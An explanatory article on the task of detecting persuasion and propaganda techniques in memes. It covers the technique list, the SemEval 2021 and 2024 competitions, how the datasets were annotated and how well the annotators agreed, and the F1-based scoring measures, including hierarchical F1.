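# Detecting persuasion techniques in memes: the work of Firoj Alam and colleagues

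## What the task asks, and the 22 techniques

Detecting persuasion techniques in memes is a problem in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a meme, here a photograph-style image with a short text on top, and must name the rhetorical and psychological devices it uses. It chooses from a fixed list that includes smears, slogans and appeals to fear. Researchers turned to memes because people understand them at a glance and share them quickly, which makes them useful in disinformation campaigns. Firoj Alam, of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and a group of co-authors led by Dimitar Dimitrov, of Sofia University, defined the task in 2021, published data for it and ran open competitions on it in 2021 and 2024.

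In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) explain the labels on meme number 125 in their data, which they recreated from images with clear licences. Its text reads "I HATE TRUMP" and "MOST TERRORIST DO". The words alone contain two techniques, Loaded Language in "HATE" and Name Calling in "TERRORIST". The picture turns the lines into a dialogue and identifies its target as Ilhan Omar, a member of the US Congress. The annotators therefore added Smears, because the exchange attacks her reputation, and Reductio ad Hitlerum, which means discrediting an idea by tying it to hated people. The meme presents Omar as a terrorist who hates Trump, which implies that hating Trump is bad. They found no technique in the picture alone. Two of the four labels therefore depend on combining text and picture, and a program that analysed only the text would miss them.

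Tasks of this kind, which need both words and picture, are called multimodal. This one is also multi-label, meaning that a meme can have any number of labels, including none, whereas ordinary classification puts each item in exactly one class. In *Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (2024), the team CLaC, which entered the 2024 competition, found that 47% of the English training texts had several techniques, 35% had one and 18% had none. For example, the sentence "Don't expect a broken government to fix itself" counts as Loaded Language, Slogans and Name Calling.

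### Three papers and two competitions

*Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), with a corpus of 950 memes and a first round of experiments. The SemEval-2021 paper describes a competition on the same memes. *SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) describes a second competition, with about 10,000 English memes and small test sets in three other languages. Dimitrov is first author of all three papers, and Alam is fourth of eight authors on both 2021 papers and second of seven on the 2024 paper. Fabrizio Silvestri, Preslav Nakov and Giovanni Da San Martino also co-wrote all three. The ACL paper uses the term "propaganda technique" and the competition papers use "persuasion technique", but both terms refer to the same list.

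Both competitions were shared tasks, in which many teams build systems for the same problem using the same data. SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks. The organisers first release training memes with their correct labels, plus a development set whose labels they withhold. Teams can submit predictions on the development set as often as they like and see their rank on a public leaderboard. The organisers then release a test set, which teams have a few days (a week in 2024) to label without feedback. Only each team's last submission counts. In 2021, 71 teams registered and 22 submitted official results; in 2024, 153 registered and 48 submitted.

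Each competition had three subtasks.

| Year | Subtask | Input | What the program must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | Text | The techniques, out of 20 |
| 2021 | 2 | Text | The techniques, out of 20, and the exact stretch of text for each |
| 2021 | 3 | Text and image | The techniques, out of 22 |
| 2024 | 1 | Text | The techniques, out of 20 in a hierarchy |
| 2024 | 2a | Text and image | The techniques, out of 22 in a hierarchy |
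| 2024 | 2b | Text and image | Whether the meme uses any technique at all |

Most entrants began with a pre-trained model, which is a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a large collection of text, images or both. They then trained it further on the labelled memes. This helps because even a few thousand memes could hardly teach a program English, let alone facts about politicians such as Ilhan Omar.

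### Where the list comes from

Earlier work on propaganda mostly judged whole articles, and Dimitrov and colleagues describe a problem with this approach in the ACL paper. In 2017, Rashkin and colleagues gave every article the label of the outlet that published it, and their model did well only on outlets that were in its training data. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on such data may learn to recognise an article's source instead of its propaganda. Looking for particular techniques in particular passages makes it harder for a model to rely on the source. It also gives readers a specific claim to check, such as whether a marked phrase is an appeal to fear.

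Da San Martino, Nakov and three co-authors took this route in 2019. They annotated a corpus of news articles, known as PTC, with 18 techniques from an inventory they had compiled themselves. The SemEval-2020 shared task on news articles used 14. The list for memes has 22, adding Smears, Glittering Generalities, Transfer and Appeal to (Strong) Emotions to the 18 from 2019. For the enlarged list, the researchers also credit an article by Anup Shah on war propaganda (2005) and a study by Abd Kadir and Sauffiyan of propaganda in a newspaper (2014). Transfer and Appeal to (Strong) Emotions apply only to images. The other 20 techniques can occur in text or images, so the text subtasks have 20 labels.

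Lists of persuasion techniques vary in length, and 22 is not a standard number. Clyde Miller used seven techniques in 1939, and Anthony Weston's handbook of arguments has 24. More recently, *UkrMeme* (2026), a study of Ukrainian memes, keeps the 22 and adds a label for memes with none. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses 25 techniques, grouped under six broad strategies.

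*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques of a 2023 SemEval task on news with a separate list of 48 misinformation strategies. Twenty of the 23 have a full or partial counterpart among the 48, but the SemEval list has large gaps, with no label for fabrication, cherry-picking, misleading statistics or false attribution. The meme list lacks these labels too. Its labels describe how a message works on its audience, so a meme that states a falsehood in neutral words could receive no label.

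### The techniques

The definitions below are shortened from the ones the annotators used. Most of the examples come from the guidelines in the ACL paper and from *Definitions*, the organisers' web page on the text techniques.

| Technique | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded Language | Words with strong emotional force, good or bad | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" |
| Name Calling or Labeling | Tagging the target as something the audience fears, hates, loves or praises | "Bush the Lesser" |
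| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of a person or thing | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" |
| Exaggeration or Minimisation | Blowing something up or playing it down | "We're going to have unbelievable intelligence" |
| Appeal to Fear or Prejudice | Winning support by stirring up anxiety about the alternative | "we must stop those refugees as they are terrorists" |
| Slogans | A short, striking phrase, sometimes with a label or stereotype in it | "Make America great again!" |
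| Whataboutism | Accusing opponents of hypocrisy in place of answering them | Meeting criticism of one's human rights record with the history of US slavery |
| Flag-Waving | Playing on national feeling, or loyalty to some other group, to justify an action or idea | "entering this war will make us have a better future in our country" |
| Straw Man | Refuting a claim that resembles the opponent's but is not it | Answering "I don't believe in any gods" as if it meant that the universe created itself |
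| Causal Oversimplification | Naming one cause or culprit where there are several | Blaming a president one month into office for the price of gas |
| Appeal to Authority | Taking a claim as true merely because an expert, or a celebrity, made it | "According to Serena Williams, our foreign policy is the best on Earth" |
| Thought-Terminating Cliché | A stock phrase that closes off discussion | "It is what it is" |
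| Black-and-White Fallacy or Dictatorship | Offering two options when there are more, or dictating a single one | "There is no alternative to war" |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discrediting an idea through the hated people who like it | "Only one kind of person can think in that way: a communist" |
| Repetition | Repeating a message until the audience accepts it | "Visit Russia before Russia visits you" |
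| Obfuscation, Intentional Vagueness, Confusion | Unclear wording that lets readers supply their own meaning | "Listen to" victims of theft, first in the sense of hearing them, then of obeying them |
| Red Herring (Presenting Irrelevant Data) | Bringing in irrelevant material to draw attention away | Turning from public safety to economic growth |
| Bandwagon | Urging people to join in because everyone else does | "90% of citizens support our initiative. You should." |
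| Smears | Damaging the reputation of a person or group | A picture and caption that together present Joe Biden as unpopular |
| Glittering Generalities (Virtue) | Attaching words or symbols the audience values to a person or issue | "Peace", "freedom", "security" |
| Appeal to (Strong) Emotions (image only) | Pictures that stir strong feelings | An image that plays on patriotism |
| Transfer (image only) | Projecting the qualities of one person, thing or symbol onto another | A hammer and sickle over photographs of two Republican politicians |

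Some of these techniques are broader than their names suggest. Name Calling includes praise as well as abuse. Reductio ad Hitlerum can involve any person or thing the audience dislikes, not just Hitler. Appeal to Authority includes citing people with no authority on the matter, which other authors list separately as Testimonial.

Many of the techniques overlap, and the organisers point out several cases. "Either we go to war or we will perish" is both an Appeal to Fear and a Black-and-White Fallacy. They label a line equating patriotism with asking no questions as Flag-Waving and note that it is also a slogan. In one of the example memes in the SemEval-2021 paper, "warmonger" counts as both Loaded Language and Name Calling; in another, "the worst senate leader ever" is both Name Calling and Exaggeration. The task allows multiple labels, so a detector should not treat the techniques as mutually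 exclusive.

Other pairs are harder to tell apart because their definitions are similar. Doubt means questioning someone's credibility, and a smear can mean calling someone's reputation into question, so the two definitions differ in little except tone. Name Calling and Smears are easier to distinguish, since a name is a phrase of two or three words and a smear in the text averages about 17. Straw Man, Red Herring and Whataboutism all leave the opponent's argument unanswered. In a straw man the speaker attacks a distorted version of the argument, in a red herring the speaker changes the subject, and in whataboutism the speaker criticizes the opponent's own conduct. Even so, a reasonable person could also take the guidelines' example of whataboutism, "Qatar spending profusely on Neymar, not fighting terrorism", for a smear.

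In images, Transfer and Reductio ad Hitlerum both work by association. Reductio ad Hitlerum discredits an idea or action by linking it to disliked people who favour it, while Transfer can make a person or object look bad or good, often through a symbol. Glittering Generalities and Appeal to (Strong) Emotions are so similar that the ACL guidelines illustrate both with the same meme.

### The hierarchy of 2024

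For the second competition Dimitrov and colleagues kept the 22 techniques and placed broader categories above them, so that a program unsure of the exact technique could name a category and earn part of the credit. They took the categories from work by Sourati and colleagues on logical fallacies and from guidelines that Piskorski and colleagues had written for annotating news. At the top are the three modes of persuasion from classical rhetoric:

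- Ethos, persuasion through character and credibility
  - Ad Hominem, attacks on the person
- Pathos, persuasion through emotion
- Logos, persuasion through argument
  - Justification, a statement with an appeal or explanation to support it
  - Reasoning
    - Distraction, drawing attention away from the topic
    - Simplification, making a problem look simpler than it is

The techniques are the end points of the hierarchy. Red Herring, for instance, belongs under Distraction. A technique can sit under more than one category, so the structure is a directed acyclic graph (its links run from general to specific and never loop back) rather than a tree. In *Fralak at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, an account of her competition system, Laken (2024) wrote out the paths for the text "Visit Russia before Russia visits you", which is labelled Repetition, Black-and-White Fallacy and Appeal to Fear. Repetition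 comes directly under Logos, which is debatable, since repeating something is hardly an argument for it. Black-and-White Fallacy comes under Logos by way of Reasoning and Simplification. Appeal to Fear has two parents, Justification (within Logos) and Pathos, which makes sense because it uses an emotion as a reason.

### Using a technique and being propaganda

In the ACL paper, Dimitrov and colleagues define propaganda as communication that aims to influence opinions or actions towards a specific goal. Whether a meme fits that definition depends on its maker's intent, which is seldom clear from a picture and a line or two of text. The researchers therefore recorded only which techniques a meme contains, not whether it is propaganda, and stated that the presence of a technique does not necessarily make a meme propaganda.

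Three years later, the labels no longer reflected this caution. Subtask 2b of the 2024 competition asks whether a meme contains at least one technique, and the two possible answers are "propagandistic" and "non propagandistic". The annotators still did not judge intent; the 2024 paper refers back to 2021 for both the list of techniques and the annotation procedure.

Under the rule of subtask 2b, a meme is "propagandistic" if it uses at least one technique. That includes the meme that the SemEval-2021 paper uses to illustrate Slogans, which reads "Vaccines. It isn't always about you.", as well as the one that casts a congresswoman as a terrorist. It also includes any meme that says "Nobody's perfect" or "Better late than never", if the annotators follow the guidelines, which give both as thought-terminating clichés. "Uses at least one technique" would be a more accurate name for the positive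 label, but the looser usage has lasted. *UkrMeme*, for example, adds the label "NO_PROPAGANDA" for memes with no technique.

### Purpose, funding and misuse

Both 2021 papers belong to Tanbih, a large project at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). Tanbih aims to limit the effect of "fake news", propaganda and media bias by making people aware of what they are reading. The ACL paper describes the dataset as a resource for research on harmful memes and suggests that technique labels could help human moderators and journalists.

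Facebook was involved from the start, as Hamed Firooz, one of the eight authors in 2021, worked at Facebook AI. The company, by then called Meta, later gave the Tanbih team $85,000 for a larger corpus, according to Tanbih's project page, *A Corpus for Persuasion Techniques in Multimodal Data*. The university's record of the same title, from HBKU, lists the project as running from 2022 to 2023, between the 2021 papers and the second competition. The team annotated about 9,000 memes for the project. Together with the 950 from 2021, that is very close to the 10,000 English memes in the 2024 dataset, so the sponsored memes probably make up most of it. The 2024 paper has no funding statement to confirm this.

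The main goal on the project page is to build a corpus and a detection algorithm and publish both. A secondary goal was to let Meta, the project's sponsor, "proactively demote contents with high deception scores", that is, show them to fewer people, and nominate them for fact-checking or hate speech detection before they go viral. The technique labels would explain these decisions. A fact-checker or the user could see, for example, that a post had been flagged for an appeal to fear, and which words or part of the image led to the flag.

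The researchers' warnings raise doubts about this plan. In both 2021 papers, they caution that someone could use the dataset to moderate memes unfairly, based on biases that may or may not relate to demographics, and that preventing this would require human moderators. In 2024, Dimitrov and colleagues again call human moderation crucial. The sponsored plan includes people at the fact-checking stage, but demoting posts before they spread would often mean demoting them before anyone has looked at them. The demotion would also rest on a deception score, and the techniques are a weak basis for one because an honest vaccination slogan and a smear both count as hits.

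## Collecting and labelling the memes

A detector learns to recognise persuasion techniques from memes that people have labelled, and the organisers grade it on other memes labelled the same way. If the annotators overlook a technique or misread its definition, the mistake affects both the training and the grade.

### The five phases of 2021

For the first dataset, Dimitrov and colleagues used their own Facebook accounts to collect English memes from public groups over several months in 2020. They began with a few groups on politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality, then followed links between groups until they had 26. Twenty-three dealt with US and Canadian politics, from left to right, and included anti-government groups and groups on gun control. The other three had more members and covered health, the pandemic, vaccines and gender equality. The researchers looked through up to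 three months of past posts in each group.

In phase 1, the annotators filtered out anything that did not fit the task's definition of a meme, such as cartoons, charts, pictures without words and words on a plain background. This removed 111 items. In the ACL paper, Dimitrov and colleagues say they also filtered out memes with no propaganda technique.

Google's Vision software then extracted the text, and the annotators corrected it by hand. They deleted user names, logos, signatures and the words on protesters' banners. They put each sentence on its own line where possible and left a blank line between blocks of text in different parts of the picture. The text subtasks keep nothing else of the layout, so these line breaks are the only hint that, for example, "I HATE TRUMP" and "MOST TERRORIST DO" might come from two different speakers.

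The team had six members, all fluent in English, ranging from undergraduates to experienced researchers in language processing. They first practised on pilot memes. In phase 2, three annotators separately marked every technique in the text of each meme, without seeing the picture, and its span, the exact stretch of text in which it occurs. In phase 3, called consolidation, the three met the other members, and all six discussed every meme, even those on which the annotators had agreed. They could add a technique that nobody had marked or drop one that all three had marked. When a text had several possible readings, they labelled it according to the most likely one.

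Phases 4 and 5 repeated these two steps for the whole meme, with all 22 techniques available. The team did not label the picture alone, because the words are part of the image. When two annotators differed, it was usually because one had missed a technique. They rarely disagreed about which technique applied, and the team discarded the five memes on which it could not reach a conclusion.

### What the picture adds

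The researchers ended up with 950 memes, which they divided into 687 for training, 63 for development and 200 for testing. The average meme has 18 words and 2.61 techniques, and the most techniques in any meme is eight. Smears appear in 63% of memes and Loaded Language in about half. Bandwagon appears in only five memes, and Red Herring and Obfuscation in seven each. If the Bandwagon memes were split proportionally, three or four would be in the training set, which is very few for a program to learn from.

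The team labelled the text first and the whole meme afterwards, so comparing the two sets of counts shows how much the labelling depends on the picture. The total rose from 1,642 labels to 2,488. Smears rose most, from 263 memes to 602, probably because the picture often identifies the person under attack. Glittering Generalities rose from 44 to 112. The image-only techniques, Transfer and Appeal to (Strong) Emotions, contributed 185 labels.

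Some of the increase could come from the annotators' second look at the text, but the figures for Loaded Language suggest that this effect was small. That technique depends almost entirely on wording, and its count rose only from 489 memes to 492.

### How far the annotators agreed

Dimitrov and colleagues measured the quality of the labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance:

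α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two annotators check 100 memes for a certain technique and disagree on ten. If each finds the technique in half the memes, chance alone would produce about 50 disagreements, and alpha is about 0.8. If each finds it in only ten memes, chance would produce about 18, and alpha drops to about 0.45. Correcting for chance matters here because most of the techniques are rare.

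The three annotators' agreement scores, measured by alpha, were 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, averaging 0.77. In the ACL paper, Dimitrov and colleagues describe this as "moderate to perfect agreement" and cite it as a reason to trust the labels. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

Such thresholds are meant for annotators who work independently, but these figures compare each annotator's labels from phases 2 and 4 with the final labels of phase 5, which the same annotator had helped to set. An annotator who argued persuasively in the meetings could get a high score even if nobody else had noticed the same techniques. In phase 4 the researchers also showed the annotators the agreed text labels so that they would concentrate on what the picture added, but any text label that an annotator left in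 place was likely to match the final one. The average of 0.77 therefore does not measure how often two people would agree if each labelled the same meme alone.

Earlier work on news suggests that annotators may agree much less with each other than with the final labels. The 2021 papers took their way of measuring agreement from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which also compared the annotators with each other. It used gamma, a stricter measure that takes the position of each span into account. Before any discussion, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.24 and 0.28. Against the final labels, the same four people scored between 0.39 and 0.74. Gamma values are not comparable with alpha values, but the rise comes from the same procedure, in which annotators discuss their labels and are then compared with the outcome.

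Annotators still show modest agreement on labels of this kind. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, a 2026 paper on tweets, reports an alpha between annotators of 0.31 for its own categories, which concern the propagandist's intent, and 0.59 for an earlier set.

### The 2024 data

For the second competition, Dimitrov and colleagues added the war in Ukraine to the list of topics and collected memes in four languages. They found too few Arabic and Macedonian memes (the paper calls the latter language North Macedonian) in Facebook groups, so they took some from Instagram. Only English has training data. The other three were surprise languages, which the organisers announced only when they released the test set.

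| Data | Training | Validation | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, techniques | 7,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| English, yes/no | 1,200 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Bulgarian | – | – | – | 436 (yes/no: 100) |
| Macedonian | – | – | – | 259 (yes/no: 100) |
| Arabic | – | – | – | 100 for text, 120 for whole memes (yes/no: 160) |

The English dataset is about ten times larger than in 2021, so even the rarest technique now has dozens of examples. The techniques are still unevenly distributed, with Smears in just over half of the memes and Obfuscation in fewer than 1%.

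| Technique (number of English memes) | 2021, text | 2021, whole meme | 2024, text | 2024, whole meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | 263 | 602 | 2,838 | 5,159 |
| Loaded Language | 489 | 492 | 2,636 | 2,644 |
| Name Calling or Labeling | 300 | 347 | 2,284 | 2,294 |
| Transfer | – | 95 | – | 2,286 |
| Appeal to Authority | 22 | 35 | 1,251 | 1,315 |
| Flag-Waving | 38 | 55 | 834 | 1,179 |
| Black-and-White Fallacy or Dictatorship | 25 | 26 | 1,079 | 1,115 |
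| Slogans | 66 | 70 | 994 | 1,024 |
| Glittering Generalities | 44 | 112 | 703 | 991 |
| Thought-Terminating Cliché | 27 | 27 | 760 | 762 |
| Appeal to Fear or Prejudice | 57 | 91 | 527 | 643 |
| Exaggeration or Minimisation | 78 | 100 | 537 | 590 |
| Doubt | 84 | 111 | 487 | 567 |
| Appeal to (Strong) Emotions | – | 90 | – | 537 |
| Whataboutism | 54 | 67 | 407 | 474 |
| Repetition | 12 | 14 | 442 | 445 |
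| Causal Oversimplification | 31 | 36 | 391 | 419 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | 13 | 23 | 94 | 170 |
| Bandwagon | 5 | 5 | 144 | 157 |
| Straw Man | 24 | 40 | 91 | 106 |
| Red Herring | 5 | 7 | 87 | 91 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 7 | 43 | 84 |
| All labels | 1,642 | 2,488 | 16,629 | 23,052 |

The mix of techniques also changed between the two datasets. Loaded Language fell from 52% of memes to 26%, while Appeal to Authority rose from 4% to 13%. New topics may explain part of this, and so may a change in how the annotators applied the definitions.

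The differences between languages are harder to attribute to the memes' content. The annotators found Transfer in 2,286 English memes, 141 Bulgarian and 113 Macedonian, but in no Arabic memes. At the English rate, about 27 of the 120 Arabic memes would have it. Appeal to (Strong) Emotions is also missing from the Arabic labels, while Appeal to Fear appears in 36% of the Arabic memes and only 6% of the English ones. The people who labelled the Arabic memes probably applied the list of techniques differently, in which case a detector trained on the English labels would score lower in Arabic for labelling memes the way it was trained to.

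The 2024 paper refers to "high inter-annotator agreement" but gives no figure. It also describes a check, used only for English, in which an expert linguist reviewed random samples of the consolidated memes and gave the annotators feedback.

### An audit of the English labels

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), which Alam co-authored, gives a much fuller and less flattering account of the English labelling. Bassi and colleagues followed the campaign with an expert in argumentation and persuasion techniques, presumably the linguist of the 2024 paper. They cite the 2021 papers for the campaign, but their sample is far too large for that dataset, and their data page, *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes*, identifies the labels as those of SemEval-2024 Task 4.

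The researchers outsourced the work to two companies, one of which labelled 9,000 memes and the other 1,000. These add up to 10,000 without the 950 memes from 2021, so the 2024 data may not include any of the older set. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and advanced English. They studied the guidelines and a video tutorial, then practised on a sample with several examples of each technique. Two annotators labelled each meme, compared with three in 2021. They labelled the text alone first, and immediately afterwards the text with the picture. They then met a consolidator to settle the final labels. The whole process cost an average of $2.06 per meme.

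Each week the expert checked and relabelled 100 consolidated memes, wrote a report on the errors and met the team to discuss them. In all, the expert checked 1,360 memes from the larger team and 301 from the smaller one, about a sixth of the total.

Bassi and colleagues measured agreement in the larger team with Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance and has the same maximum of 1. They calculated it separately for each weekly session:

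| Comparison | Kappa, range over the sessions |
|---|---|
| Individual annotators and the expert | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Individual annotators and the consolidated labels | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Consolidated labels and the expert | 0.46 to 0.61 |

Agreement between the annotators was low before consolidation. The meetings helped, since the consolidated labels were much closer to the expert's than the individual ones. But a kappa of 0.46 to 0.61 still means a lot of disagreement about the labels that systems must reproduce. It may also overstate the agreement, because the expert was revising labels that the team had already agreed on and may have let doubtful ones stand.

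The middle row is the closest equivalent to the 2021 figures, and it is far below their average of 0.77. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, and the 2021 annotators had the advantage of seeing the agreed text labels. They may also have been better at the task. Whatever the reason for the gap, the 2021 average can't be used to judge the quality of the 2024 labels.

Bassi and colleagues also tested whether the annotators agreed more with each other in the weeks when their labels were more accurate. The correlations were low and non-significant, and they concluded that agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness. The reasoning is sound, since two people can share the same misunderstanding. But the correlations are weak evidence for the conclusion, because with about 13 weekly sessions only a strong relationship would have been significant.

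In correcting the labels, the expert judged that the team had missed 1,102 techniques, added 706 that were absent, and chosen the wrong technique for a marked span 193 times. Wrong additions came in bursts, mainly of Thought-Terminating Cliché, Loaded Language and Repetition, and fell quickly after the expert discussed them with the team. The team kept missing techniques throughout the campaign, especially Loaded Language, Name Calling and Smears. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the additions came from misunderstood definitions, which training can correct, and the omissions from overload, lapses of attention or different readings of a meme.

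The changes between the 2021 and 2024 datasets fit this pattern. The three techniques that the annotators kept missing all became less common, while the shares of memes labelled with Thought-Terminating Cliché and Repetition each roughly tripled. Differences in the memes themselves could also explain these changes, but the same label may not mean quite the same thing in both datasets, which matters to anyone combining them.

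The larger team received no feedback during the first week and made significantly fewer errors after it. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the expert's influence or from ordinary practice. The expert could also be wrong, and the research team checked the expert's labels only by informally reviewing a sample.

Because expert time is expensive, the paper includes a model for scheduling the expert's visits. It assumes that each labelling decision is wrong with probability *p*, that each undetected error has a cost and that each visit has a fee. If the expert finds *Z* errors, the error rate falls to *p* / (1 + *bZ*), where *b* represents how much the annotators learn from each error. The best schedule minimises the total cost over the rest of the campaign. With the researchers' settings, an expert who checks 362 decisions at an error rate of 0.8 would find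 about 290 errors, and the rate would fall to about 0.71. For a starting error rate of 0.8, the model recommends a visit after 294 decisions, or about 80 memes.

The calculated cost of the model's schedule is 4,716, compared with 5,469 for the regular visits that took place. Bassi and colleagues warn against taking this 14% saving literally, because the model assumes that errors only decline, whereas the real error rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh visits.

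For anyone building a detector, the omissions are the most serious finding. If a meme contains a Smear that the gold labels (those treated as correct) leave out, a program is penalised for finding it. The expert's checks could not have corrected most of these omissions, because more than 8,300 of the 10,000 memes never went through them. The researchers released each annotator's labels along with the gold ones, so developers can at least see which labels were disputed and give them less weight.

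### From the dataset to the wider internet

Even with perfect labels, these datasets would not show how common the techniques are online. Only 36 of the 950 memes in the 2021 dataset have no technique, mostly because the team filtered such memes out. The smaller English dataset for the yes/no question in 2024 has 1,500 memes with a technique and 750 without, and such an exact ratio suggests that the organisers chose it. Both collections also come largely from political groups, and Dimitrov and colleagues caution that they may not represent other subjects.

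This affects how a detector would perform in practice. A detector might flag 90% of the memes that use a technique and wrongly flag 20% of those that don't. On data with the two-to-one ratio, 90% of its flags would be correct. On a feed where only one meme in ten used a technique, about a third would be. A platform would have to label a random sample of its own memes to know which figure was closer to what it would see.

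## Scoring a detector

A program's answer for a meme can be partly right. It may find Smears but miss Loaded Language, or add a technique that the annotators did not mark. The two competitions used four measures to score such answers.

| Year | Subtask | Official measure | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1, techniques in the text | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
| 2021 | 2, techniques and their spans | F1 with credit for partial overlap | Precision, recall |
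| 2021 | 3, techniques in the whole meme | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
| 2024 | 1, techniques in the text | Hierarchical F1 | Hierarchical precision, recall |
| 2024 | 2a, techniques in the whole meme | Hierarchical F1 | Hierarchical precision, recall |
| 2024 | 2b, any technique or none | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |

### Precision, recall and two ways to average

All four measures build on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold labels that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

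F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The same number comes from a formula that is easier to use by hand:

F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (predicted labels + gold labels)

Micro F1 pools the labels for all techniques and applies the formula once. Macro F1 applies it to each technique separately and averages the results, so a rare technique such as Bandwagon counts as much as Smears.

A program that always predicts "Smears" shows the difference between micro and macro F1. On all 950 memes in the 2021 dataset, it would make 950 predictions, 602 of them correct, and there are 2,488 gold labels. Its micro F1 would be 2 × 602 ÷ (950 + 2,488) = 0.350. Its F1 on Smears alone would be 2 × 602 ÷ (950 + 602) = 0.776, but it would score zero on the other 21 techniques, so its macro F1 would be only 0.035. In the 2021 competition, Dimitrov and colleagues used this program as their majority baseline,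 a system that always predicts the most frequent label. On the 200 test memes, its micro F1 was 0.354 and its macro F1 was 0.036.

A micro F1 of 0.35 on whole memes is therefore not impressive. But a system with a low micro F1 can still be useful. LT3-UGent scored 0.332 in subtask 3, below the baseline, and came 14th of 15. Its macro F1 of 0.264 was the second best, so it was better than most of its rivals at finding the less common techniques.

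Macro F1 can depend on very few memes. If a technique occurs in only one test meme, a single answer can change its F1 from 0 to 1, and the macro average of 22 techniques by 0.045. The best macro F1 in that subtask was 0.273, only 0.009 higher than LT3-UGent's.

### Two results for one baseline

In the ACL paper, Dimitrov and colleagues also report a baseline that always predicts Smears, on a test set of the same size. It scores 29.04% and 3.12% there, or 0.290 and 0.031, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The baseline involves no training or chance, so it should score the same every time on the same memes and labels.

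A mix-up of labels seems more likely than different test sets, because the random baselines in the two papers agree to within rounding (7.06 and 5.15 in one, 0.071 and 0.052 in the other), which suggests that the memes were the same. Always answering "Loaded Language", the baseline for the text subtask, would score 2 × 492 ÷ (950 + 2,488) = 0.286 on the whole dataset, with a macro F1 of 0.031, and both numbers are very close to the ACL figures. Neither paper confirms this, and until someone reruns the baseline it is safer not to compare scores from the two papers directly.

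### Partial credit for spans

In subtask 2 of 2021, requiring exact span boundaries would have been harsh, since a program that marks one word too few has still found the technique. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore gave credit for overlap:

C(s, t, h) = (|s ∩ t| ÷ h) × δ

Here *s* is a predicted span, *t* is a gold span and |s ∩ t| is the number of characters they share. The factor δ is 1 if both spans have the same technique and 0 otherwise. The divisor *h* is the length of the predicted span for precision and of the gold span for recall. Precision is the sum of these credits divided by the number of predicted spans, and recall is the sum divided by the number of gold spans.

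In their example, the gold span is the 16-character phrase "stupid and petty", labelled Loaded Language. If a program marked only "stupid" and gave it the right label, its recall would be 6/16 = 0.375, its precision 6/6 = 1, and its F1 0.545. If it labelled the same word Name Calling, it would score zero.

Every span has equal weight, so a two-word insult counts as much as a 22-word piece of whataboutism. If predictions of the same technique overlap, the formula as printed would count the shared characters twice, which could push recall above 1. Anyone reimplementing the measure can avoid this by merging those predictions first.

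### Hierarchical F1

The 2024 measure gives credit for near misses in meaning. It takes three steps:

1. Add to the gold labels all the categories above them in the hierarchy.
2. Do the same for the predicted labels.
3. Calculate precision, recall and F1 on the two enlarged sets.

Dimitrov and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented graph in which the true label and the program's wrong label have the same three ancestors. Each label and its ancestors form a set of four, and the two sets share three members, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the program had named only the shared parent, its set would have three members, all correct, so precision would be 1, recall 0.75 and F1 0.857.

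The example fits part of the real hierarchy. Black-and-White Fallacy has three ancestors (Simplification, Reasoning and Logos), and Causal Oversimplification has the same three. Other techniques have fewer categories above them, and there the same kind of mistake costs more:

| True technique | Ancestors | Wrong technique with the same ancestors | Parent category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-White Fallacy | 3 | Causal Oversimplification: 0.75 | Simplification: 0.857 |
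| Smears | 2 | Name Calling: 0.667 | Ad Hominem: 0.80 |
| Repetition | 1 | Obfuscation: 0.50 | Logos: 0.667 |

This scoring method rewards caution. Suppose a program has established that a meme uses some form of Simplification, but not which one. Naming the category scores 0.857. Naming a specific technique scores 1 if it is right and 0.75 if it is wrong, so it gives a higher average score only when it has more than a 43% chance of being right.

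Two teams measured the gain from predicting categories as well as techniques. In *EURECOM at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Peskine, Troncy and Papotti, 2024), three language models scored between 0.012 and 0.017 higher when trained to predict the eight categories and the 20 text techniques than when trained on the techniques alone. The system in *BAMBAS at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Vasconcelos, Matos and colleagues, 2024) gained 0.006 from adding three categories, through higher recall at almost the same precision. These gains are small, but a system can make them without getting any better at naming techniques. A moderator learns little from a category such as "Simplification", and even less from "Logos".

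On the SemEval task website, the organisers described a stricter rule, under which a wrong technique earns nothing and only an ancestor of the correct technique earns partial credit. In their example, a detector predicts Black-and-White Fallacy when the answer is Red Herring. This earns nothing under the website's rule but 0.5 under the paper's formula, because both techniques belong to Reasoning and Logos.

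The published scores evidently follow the formula. The baseline for English text always predicts Smears and has a hierarchical precision of 0.477. Only 28% of the English texts contain a smear, so its precision would be about 0.28 under the stricter rule. The difference must come from memes with related techniques, such as Name Calling.

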